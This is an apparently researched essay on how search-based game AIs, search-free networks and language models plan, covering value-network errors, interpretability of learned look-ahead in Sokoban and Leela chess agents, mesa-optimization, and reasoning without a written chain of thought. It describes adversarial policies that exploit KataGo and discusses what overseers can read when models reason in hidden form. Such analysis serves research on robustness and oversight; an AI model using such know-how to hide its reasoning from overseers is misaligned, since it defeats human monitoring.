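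The method suits these mazes especially well because moves have predictable outcomes, the maze does not change again during the test, and returning to an earlier state can never help. In continuous environments, exact repeats are rare, so the developer has to decide how similar two states must be to count as a loop. Tamassia and Böhmer also mention an alternative by Pettet and colleagues, which keeps the learned values out of the search tree and takes a weighted combination of those values and the search's own estimates.

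### Errors that search hides

A network's value estimates can be poor even when the rules and goal stay the same, because it has seen some positions rarely or never. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors in tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Perfect play is known for all three games, so they could compare the network's answers with the correct ones.

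Researchers compared the AlphaZero network's value estimates with the true result in every legal tic-tac-toe position. AlphaZero with search played optimally, but its value output was badly wrong in some positions. In about 4% of positions, the squared error was above 3, where the maximum is 4. An error that large means the network fairly confidently predicted a loss in a won position, or the reverse. Errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training.

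In his doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) replayed the tic-tac-toe matches with the policy network alone, and its results were considerably worse than optimal. Some of that loss may come from sampling moves at random, as in the MuZero tests. Search can also hide errors easily in tic-tac-toe, because a game lasts at most nine moves and even a short search often reaches finished games, where the rules supply the exact result.

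The two outputs of the network also contradicted each other. In some positions the policy output chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training loss has one term for each output, and neither term requires them to agree. To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the values of the positions one move ahead into a second set of move probabilities:

$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}$$

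Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. They then calculated the KL divergence between the program's usual move probabilities and these new ones, which is zero when the two are identical.

This measure exaggerates the problem, so the individual contradictions are better evidence than the averages. Because values range only from −1 to 1, the best move can never get more than about 7.4 times the probability of the worst. In a Connect Four position with one winning move and six losing ones, perfect values would give the winning move only 55%, while a perfect policy would give it 100%. The divergence would be 0.59 even though neither output is wrong.

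To find errors in the larger games, the researchers made AlphaZero play its least favoured move in 100,000 games against itself, which led to positions that its training had neglected. They collected 10,241 positions near the end of 4×4 games, and more than 50,000 in Connect Four, where three separately trained networks all had squared errors above 1. The errors are numerous, but these totals don't measure how often a normal game would run into one.

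Grupen and colleagues reduced the errors by changing the training. Their agent sometimes chose its moves with the value output instead of the search, which exposed disagreements between the two. They also added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, choosing the copy whose estimated value differed most from the original's. On the difficult positions, the average squared error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 in the 4×4 game and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. According to the thesis, the policy network also became much stronger at tic-tac-toe without search, though still not optimal.

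Ordinary self-play may never correct such errors, because the search avoids the positions where they occur. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives a chess example in which the network rated White as slightly better, although Black was. Standard search did not enter the position, so it would not have become training data. The paper's modified search enters positions like this one so that the next round of training can correct the network.

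### How much search helps against attacks in Go

An opponent can also look for positions that a program misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained networks to exploit KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Their main attacker, which loses to human amateurs, beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

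This attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It won 82% when KataGo searched a million positions and 72% at ten million, though those two figures come from only 50 games each. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated the tests on programs trained against such attacks. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attacks to its training, and the researchers trained their own version through nine rounds of attack and defence. The last column below converts the win rates into the Elo points the defender gained per doubling of its search.

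| Defender | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 → 10 million | 97% → 72% | About 40 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 → 65,536 | 65% → 27% | About 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 → 65,536 | 75% → 56% | About 40 |
| Nine-round version, against its final attacker | 4,096 → 65,536 | 59% → 42% | About 30 |
| Nine-round version, against a separately trained attacker | 512 → 4,096 | 81% → 4% | About 270 |

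Search therefore helped greatly against one attack and only modestly against the others. For comparison, the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues gained about 120 points per doubling, but their searches were much smaller, and extra simulations usually matter more in small searches. Tseng and colleagues used a fairer baseline, which was how quickly a program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. None of the defended programs improved strongly by that standard against their most effective attackers.

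KataGo's value estimates suggest why the ring attack works even against so much search. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its winning chance at more than 99% for most of the game, and that the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring. Until the search reaches the capture, most of its leaf values are wrong in the same way, much as the old values were in front of the closed door.

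Another of their attacks tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% once KataGo searched eight positions per move. Even a search this small can reach the final score, because two passes end a game of Go. But when the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly, instead of assuming that KataGo would play without one, its win rate rose to 88%.

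### When the model is wrong too

A search that uses an outdated map of the small grid would plan a route through the closed door. Engineers can correct a map or a set of rules by hand, but a learned model may need new data before its predictions change.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent built to be as similar as possible but without the learned model and search. They trained both agents on a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, then gave them new tasks with different rewards.

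| Training set | Agent | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% |
| 10 tasks | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% |
| 45 tasks | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| 45 tasks | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% |

MuZero did better on the new tasks, but it still failed most of the time. It was not given the new rewards, so it had to plan with reward predictions learned from the old tasks. In the devaluation test, by contrast, the rat knows that it no longer wants the food. Anand and colleagues suggest that the training data and the model were also biased toward what mattered in the old tasks. After further training on the new tasks, MuZero reached 94.1% and Q-learning 80.1% in the smaller set, but they were about equal in the larger set, at 76.7% and 78.1%.

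Some planners generate intermediate states and then try to reach them. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most such agents pursue these states even when they are impossible to reach. Adding a network that evaluates whether a target is reachable substantially improved several kinds of planner. Zhao also found that planning at decision time helped agents in environments unlike those in training, as long as the planner focused on the relevant parts of the situation.

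### Varied training as a substitute

A network without search can handle a change if its input shows the change and its training included enough similar changes. Anand and colleagues tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that can generate unlimited levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game, then played new ones. They saw the screen, so they could see each new layout. The maximum scaled score was 1.

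The Q-learning agent scored 0.36 and MuZero scored 0.50. When the Q-learning agent also learned a model but didn't use it to plan, its score rose to 0.45. Most of MuZero's advantage therefore came from what the network learned by predicting the future. The remaining 0.05 can't be attributed to search at decision time alone, because MuZero also uses search to compute its training targets.

Training MuZero to also predict its own future internal representations helped even more, raising its score to 0.64. All the agents did better on new levels after training on more levels. The extra prediction tasks barely helped with only 10 training levels but helped considerably with 100 or more. Tamassia and Böhmer cite a similar result by Min and Motani, who found that AlphaZero adapted better to new versions of tic-tac-toe after training on varied versions of the game.

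In Go, training KataGo on the right positions protected it against the ring attack better than a large increase in search did. The 2022 version lost 72% of its games to the attack while searching ten million positions per move. Its developers then began some training games from ring positions, at first just 0.08% of the total. A later version trained this way lost none of 50 games to the same attacker while searching only 32 positions per move.

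This protection did not extend far beyond the attack that KataGo had trained on. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it then won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 positions per move. Its new strategy captured a ring in only a slightly different way. More search still helped, reducing the attacker's win rate to 17.5% over 40 games when KataGo searched 100,000 positions.

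## Whether the network still looks ahead inside

Removing the search program also removes the tree, the visit counts and the simulated positions. The network may still do some lookahead, because its layers could work out part of a continuation before it outputs a move.

In the trap described earlier, taking a pawn allowed the opponent to give checkmate. A network that avoids the capture could be doing one of three things:

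- It may apply heuristics, which are rules about the current position, such as a learned tendency to avoid captures when the king has few defenders.
- It may look ahead along one line. Its layers would then represent the capture and the checkmating reply, and the reply would lower the score of the capture.
- It may compare several lines, working out what follows the capture and what follows the defensive move, and output the move with the better outcome. This is search in the full sense.

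All three produce the same move here, so it is impossible to tell from a good result which one the network used. The difference matters in unfamiliar positions, where a heuristic may no longer apply. It also matters to overseers, who would want to know what an internal search was optimizing for.

### Why training might produce a search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They call a trained network that fits this definition a mesa-optimizer. Useful behaviour alone is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

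They argue that varied tasks favour learned search. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of options, so choosing one move out of 32 takes five bits. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits in total, and the task consists of $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning stored responses, which it has to divide among the $N$ situations. It can also spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search routine, which then supplies $x$ bits afresh in every situation. Each situation receives

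$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

and training should favour the $x$ that makes this sum largest.

To see how variety matters, suppose each bit of internal search takes ten bits of training, so $f(x) = 10x$. The sum becomes $P/N + x(1 - 10/N)$. When $N$ is below 10, the bracket is negative, so the best choice is no internal search. When $N$ is exactly 10, the amount of search makes no difference. When $N$ is above 10, the network should search as much as its computing capacity allows. The table assumes $P = 1{,}000$ and a network with room for at most 20 bits of search.

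| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation without internal search | With 20 bits of internal search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 180 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 |

The switch is this abrupt only because each additional unit of search uses the same amount of resources. If each unit used more than the last, the best amount of search would grow gradually with $N$.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The assumption that every situation needs its own policy is clearly false in chess. The same few ideas apply to thousands of positions with a trapped king, so the effective $N$ is far smaller than the number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favour compact solutions, and a search routine can be compact. For example, describing a general way to find a path through a long maze takes less space than writing down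 every turn.

Other pressures work against learned search. A penalty on running time favours stored heuristics, because they shift computation into training. A network that must answer in a single pass is similarly limited, while one with memory that persists between steps has more time to compute. Gradient descent also changes a network in small steps, so it may never produce a search routine if a partly formed one doesn't improve performance.

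Simple games do not need search, and Hubinger and colleagues give tic-tac-toe as an example. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play on a three-by-three board. In one position with six empty squares, the model wrote that only one was empty, yet it chose an optimal move. The paper's interpretation is that the model used features in the prompt and did not search internally from the actual board.

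Hubinger and colleagues thought that a chess network trained to play well by ordinary reinforcement learning would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Strong chess networks that play without search now exist, although they learned from the results of search programs. Researchers have begun to examine these networks' layers.

### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

Some of the clearest evidence comes from agents that had no search program even in training. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019) used rewards alone to train a network called DRC on several puzzle games, including Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the MuZero experiments. DRC keeps a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square, and can update this memory several times before each move.

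"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" judged planning by whether the agent could handle new situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra time to compute. After a billion training steps, the best version solved 99% of new levels of the puzzle game Sokoban. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues tested the effect of time by making trained agents wait up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, but the network kept updating its memory. Performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, without a memory laid out like the board, did not improve.

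One would expect this from a planner, but there are other explanations. For example, each update passes information only a short distance across the board, so a network that relied on heuristics might also need several updates before it could use information from the whole level.

An explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A larger version of DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% in 10 hours.

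### Plans inside the Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for plans inside a DRC agent. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. If a very simple probe succeeds, the activations must already contain that information in an accessible form.

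For every square, the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for a square, but it predicted far better than a probe given the board itself. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

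The routes also changed while the agent was computing. They grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. They also gave examples of the agent changing its plan after walls appeared or disappeared. In the mazes discussed earlier, by contrast, the network could not detect that an opening had moved.

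A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, then changed the activations to mark the short route as "never" and the long one as the way to go. With edits to the third layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. Edits to the first layer redirected boxes in only 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random edits.

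During training, extra thinking time began to help reliably only once the probes could decode the plans well.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found how another DRC agent builds its plans. Its memory consists of sheets of numbers called channels, with one number for each square. In many channels, a high number means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction, such as right. The researchers could read the plan directly from these path channels without training a probe. They then traced the algorithm through the network's weights:

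1. **Start.** Filters that detect boxes and targets activate a few path squares next to them.
2. **Extend.** Other filters lengthen these pieces of path, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it.
3. **Prune.** Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. Another route can then take its place.
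4. **Choose.** If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the one with the higher activation suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

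Understanding the algorithm also let the researchers make it work on a larger board. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they strengthened the extension filters by a factor of 1.4. They found the same kinds of filters and the same competition between routes in four other trained networks.

This agent compares alternative routes, and its extension filters contain part of a model of the game because they encode where a push moves a box. It therefore does more than follow heuristics or a single line of play. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a mesa-optimizer. They compare its path activations to action values because targets raise the activations, obstacles lower them, and the network uses them to choose.

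It is more debatable whether these activations amount to an objective represented inside the network. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, but the activations do not fall as a path gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of that route meet first. The researchers could make it take the longer route by exploiting this.

DRC's design also makes such an algorithm unusually easy to learn, because its memory is laid out like the board and it updates that memory repeatedly. These agents show that internal search can develop without a search program, but we can't infer from them how often it develops in networks that learn by copying one.

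### One line of play in Leela

Leela's T82 network learned from search results, and it passes each position through its 15 layers only once. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network represents future moves.

In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4. The researchers could check this because T82 has a separate list of activations for each square. They used about 22,500 puzzles that T82 solved and a weaker Leela network did not.

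Their first method was activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that spoiled the solution but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They ran T82 on both versions, then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the changed position into the run on the original. If the correct move became less likely, the network was using information stored on that square.

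In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had changed, patching the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

They then examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between squares. For each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, a head computes a number that controls how much information moves from one to the other. In head L12H12, one of these numbers controls how much information moves from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting only this number to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in the probability of the correct move. Setting the other 4,095 to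 zero had much less effect.

Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. The researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook makes the third move, the rook heads could help work out what it attacks from its new square. In 60% of the puzzles tested, blocking this information reduced the probability of the correct first move by at least as much as a drop from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

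A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

Rules about the current position alone cannot easily explain all these results. The network represents a later move, uses information about its consequences and carries information back to the first move. But the puzzles were specially selected, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that T82 looks ahead in every position, and they tested only one line of play at a time.

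### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to later moves. Patching the destination of the fifth move, counting both players' moves, affected the choice of the first in most puzzle types. Patching the destination of the seventh had only a small effect, and a probe on T82 predicted that destination only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Seven moves therefore seems to be close to the limit of T82's lookahead.

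The mechanism varied with the type of position. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. A different head played a larger part in lines without checkmate. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves when the same capture pattern occurred later in the line, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each depth.

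To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible ones, A and B. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30% and be confident about what followed. Only about 600 of roughly four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move of line B often made the first move of line A more likely, and vice versa.

This suggests that the score of each first move depends on its own continuation. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines internally, because move probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the score of one leading move automatically makes the other more likely. Even so, a network that works out two continuations and outputs the move with the higher score is doing a simple form of search. Cruz adds that the results cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

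Lin, Jin and colleagues (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026) examined how BT4, a newer Leela network, handles competing moves. They approximated each of its layers with a substitute built from many simple features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features have a clear meaning, such as "an enemy rook guards this square". The researchers switched features off one at a time and found which ones affected the probability of a move and how the features affected one another.

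The network's top two moves depended on largely separate features. They shared about 13 of their 100 most influential features, an average overlap of 7.05%. The overlap fell to 1.63% when the network strongly favoured one move. In those positions, switching off a feature changed later features by an average of 67.1% for the same move and 1.8% for the other.

BT4 therefore evaluates candidate moves in parallel, but each evaluation could still consist of heuristics. The design also encourages separate evaluations, because the network calculates each move's final score from the squares where the move starts and ends.

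One position shows how these evaluations can go wrong. White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture. When the researchers switched off the feature that detected White's own pawn on g2, the checkmating move's probability rose to 90.6%, even though that pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate. Lin and colleagues think the network was giving too much weight to defence.

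### What a fixed number of layers can do

A network like T82 performs at most 15 layers of computation in sequence for each position. This does not limit it to looking 15 moves ahead, because one layer can do more than extend a line by one move. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer that finds its way through a network of connected points. With $k$ layers, it can look

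$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps ahead, which is 3 steps for four layers, 9 for six and 4,097 for fifteen. A horizon can grow this fast if each layer joins two stretches of path into one that is twice as long. The paper also proves that a transformer can learn this construction from suitably chosen step-by-step solutions.

We shouldn't expect a chess network to look thousands of moves ahead, because chess lines branch at every move. After each layer, T82 holds 768 numbers for each of 64 squares, or about 49,000. That is too few to record separately each of the roughly 810,000 positions in a full tree four moves deep, so the network has to leave out most lines or summarize them.

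Such a network does a fixed amount of computation per position. It can recognize familiar patterns, combine several of them and follow a few promising lines, but it can't compute for longer when a position is difficult. A tree search can run more simulations, and a recurrent network such as DRC can take more steps. The fixed computation may help explain why Leela-CF, the transformer in the earlier checkmate tests, found the first move less reliably as the mates became longer.

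Some evidence suggests that stronger play uses more of the available depth. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia, an eight-layer network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. When the rating was set higher, with the weights unchanged, the most influential attention heads for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, were in deeper layers. A network might recognize a fork from the arrangement of the pieces, so this shift alone is not evidence of looking ahead.

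### Correct moves that later layers override

A network may also find the right move internally and then output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek showed this in T82, the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead.

A method called the logit lens shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It takes the activations from that layer, skips the contributions of the remaining layers and passes the result to the part of the network that outputs moves. The resulting players improved slowly through the middle layers and then quickly, with ratings of 1,082 after 11 layers, 1,670 after 14 and 2,268 after all 15.

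The final layers improve play overall, but they also discard some correct solutions. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", all of which a weaker network found difficult. In each one, an intermediate layer chose the correct first move but the full network did not. The full network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, which showed that it could follow the solution after the first step.

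In this filtered set, 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and 45.6% ended in checkmate. The network replaced the correct move with a quiet one, neither a capture nor a check, in 68.3% of cases. Sacrifices were less common in a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, where they made up 57% of the forgotten solutions and 26% of the solutions to solved puzzles.

The network's value output usually did not match its choice of move. In 97.0% of the filtered puzzles, the value output gave a higher winning chance to the position after the correct move than to the one after the move the network chose.

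Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that look-ahead was still working. The third move's destination still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one example, setting the same single number in L12H12 to zero lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Another move had a higher probability, but the correct move's probability still depended on look-ahead.

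In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the change came in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

The researchers suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. They used formulas from an older version of Stockfish to measure how each layer's favoured moves affected king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later ones gave more weight to protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

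To test this explanation, they calculated the direction in the network's activations that increased its emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of the filtered puzzles. In the broader set, it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten solutions and raised the overall success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

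These results support the explanation, but the 71.7% probably overstates how much of the effect comes from removing an override. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved before, so it did more than uncover existing solutions. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so any push toward aggressive play would help solve them. The earlier experiment with training on puzzle solutions also showed that a better puzzle score doesn't guarantee stronger play.

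When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so bad training targets do not explain the network's mistakes. The second-to-last layer matched the search's visit distribution better than the final layer did in 77.5% of cases. Such positions probably never occurred in training, so training would not have corrected a preference for safety that helps in ordinary games.

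The full Leela engine can correct these mistakes if it searches long enough. It would need less search to do so if it took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer, but the final layer helps the search on puzzles that the network already solves. When the policy network plays alone, there is no search to correct the override, so it plays the wrong move even though its earlier layers had found the right one.

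## Language models that answer without written reasoning

A chess network without search makes one pass through its layers and outputs a move. A language model also makes one pass for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. But it can write many tokens before it answers, and each pass takes in everything written so far. Researchers call this preliminary text a chain of thought, and developers now train many models to produce long ones.

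Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares a model's written reasoning to the working people jot down for a hard maths problem. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested whether this helps on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Writing out the steps helped models avoid the tempting answers, although ChatGPT-4 solved 24% of the tasks without writing them out.

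### How far the comparison with search holds

Let $x$ be a question, $z$ the written steps and $y$ the answer. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes written reasoning with the formula

$$P(y, z \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

When asked for 12 × 3, the model first writes 6 + 30 and then 36. Without written reasoning, it has to go directly from the question to the answer.

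Writing out reasoning steps, like running a tree search, adds computation on the current problem at decision time. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer runs about 60,000 layers in sequence instead of 60. It can also write more for a harder question, as a search can run more simulations.

Written reasoning usually has no simulator. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, whereas a language model that writes "if I send this email, the client will agree" is only predicting the client's response. An early mistake can make every later step wrong. Running code or consulting a tool can correct some of these mistakes.

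A chain of thought usually has no stated objective. It may compare two plans in words without scoring them, whereas a tree search scores every leaf and chooses a move by a fixed rule. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) taught language models to search in games, where the objective is to win. They regard how to design good value functions for general conversation as an open question.

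There is also no guarantee that the written steps caused the answer. AlphaGo Zero plays the move with the most visits, so the search record determines the move. In the formula above, the answer depends on $x$ as well as $z$, so a network can work out the answer from the question without using the written steps. One way to test this is to change "6 + 30" to "6 + 40" before the model answers. A model that adds the written numbers will output 46, while one that has memorized the product will still output 36. This test is the text equivalent of the activation patching that Jenner and colleagues used on chess networks.

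Extra tokens might also help regardless of what they contain. In some experiments, the prompt includes filler after the question, such as a count from 1 to some number. The count contains no steps of the solution, but the additional tokens may give the network more room to compute. A better score would not prove that they do, because the prompt also describes the filler as extra space for working on the problem, and that wording may improve the score by signaling that a correct answer is expected.

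Several different practices can lead a model to answer with little or no written reasoning, and they change different parts of the system.

| Practice | Change in training | Computation before the answer | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching reasoning off | None | One pass per answer token | The answer |
| Internalizing the steps | The model learns to answer without steps it once wrote | One pass per answer token | The answer |
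| Training on search results | The model learns moves or values that a search computed | One pass per output token | The move and any values the model lists |
| Reasoning in hidden vectors | The model learns to reuse its own activations | Extra passes or loops | The answer and any remaining text |

Developers also use the term "distillation" for training a small model on a larger model's full chains of thought. This method does not belong in the table because the small model still learns to write out reasoning steps before each answer. It saves computation because each pass is smaller, whereas a network that has learned only the final answers makes fewer passes.

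### Switching the reasoning off

Some developers let users choose how much a model reasons. Google Cloud offers a "minimal" level for certain Gemini models, which is as close as possible to a thinking budget of zero, and recommends it for simple tasks that would not benefit from extensive reasoning. The lowest level for Gemini 3.1 Pro is "low", and according to Google Cloud the Gemini 4 models do not support "minimal" either, so users cannot bring these models' reasoning close to zero with this setting.

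A model that has learned to reason before answering may do worse without reasoning than its knowledge would allow. If training rewards only the answers it gives after reasoning, nothing directly corrects its immediate guesses. Hamrick and colleagues saw a similar problem in block stacking, where an agent's performance collapsed without search because search had always corrected its network's errors during training.

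The cleanest measurement runs the same model with and without written reasoning. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) instead covers nine models, some conventional and some tuned for long reasoning, on tasks that could all benefit from step-by-step working, including mathematics, calendar planning, navigation and spatial reasoning. Differences between conventional and reasoning models can also come from their training, so they don't measure what either kind of model would lose without its written steps.

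*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, measures how much models can do without a written chain of thought (CoT). It uses a time horizon, which is the time a person typically needs for a task that the model completes half the time. If a model answers half of the questions that take people three minutes, its horizon is three minutes. The researchers used 43 benchmarks from different domains.

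These horizons are growing more slowly than horizons with reasoning. Kwa and colleagues earlier found that the horizon for software tasks doubled every 182 days when models could write out their reasoning and act over many steps. Without written steps, doubling took about twice as long. The table shows how much horizons would grow over two years at these rates.

| Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
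|---|---|---|
| Software tasks with written reasoning | 182 days | 16-fold |
| Fastest-growing domain without it | 246 days | 7.8-fold |
| All domains without it | About 364 days | 4-fold |
| Slowest-growing domain without it | 387 days | 3.7-fold |

At the overall rates, the horizon with reasoning would grow four times as much as the horizon without it. Redwood Research attributes the difference to written reasoning, which it considers the source of most capability gains since GPT-4. But the tasks also differed. Kwa and colleagues measured software work, where a model can run a program and learn from the result, while the other study used questions the model had to answer immediately. Some of those questions test factual recall, which needs little reasoning at any horizon.

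A time horizon is an average, and models can fail at tasks that people find easy. A reader's comment on *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons*, the LessWrong version of the study, reports that GPT-5.5 without written reasoning cannot reliably count down while replacing every multiple of 7 with a particular word, even for numbers below 100. The commenter relates this to a broader weakness in retrieving several facts and combining them within a single pass.

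### Training the written steps away

Developers can also train a model to answer without writing out its steps, which is the closest counterpart in language models to distilling a search. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) explains that written steps show the model how to reach the answer during training and serve as a scratchpad afterwards. Implicit chain of thought keeps the training benefit but removes the scratchpad.

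The paper's method, stepwise internalization, does this gradually. For 12 × 34, the written working could be 48 + 360.

1. The model learns to write the working, 48 + 360, followed by the answer, 408.
2. Developers remove part of the working from the training examples and continue training. The model now has to do the missing part in its layers.
3. They repeat this until no working remains and the model goes straight from 12 × 34 to 408.

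A model without chain-of-thought training is trained only on the question and the final answer, so it has to learn a method without being shown one. Similarly, an AlphaZero network's training targets contain the search's conclusions but not the tree that led to them. By contrast, stepwise internalization starts with the full working and removes it only after the model has learned to produce it.

A 2023 paper on knowledge distillation describes a method in which a teacher model writes out its reasoning steps and a second network, the emulator, learns to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question alone. The system can then use these predicted states in place of the written steps.

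How much written reasoning a model can omit depends partly on whether the steps can be done in parallel. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. With eight bits, the model can find the parity of four pairs, combine those four results into two, and combine the two into the answer. A model that writes these seven results one at a time takes seven sequential steps.

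```
Level 3:                answer
                       /      \
Level 2:          4 bits      4 bits
                  /    \      /    \
Level 1:       pair   pair  pair   pair
```

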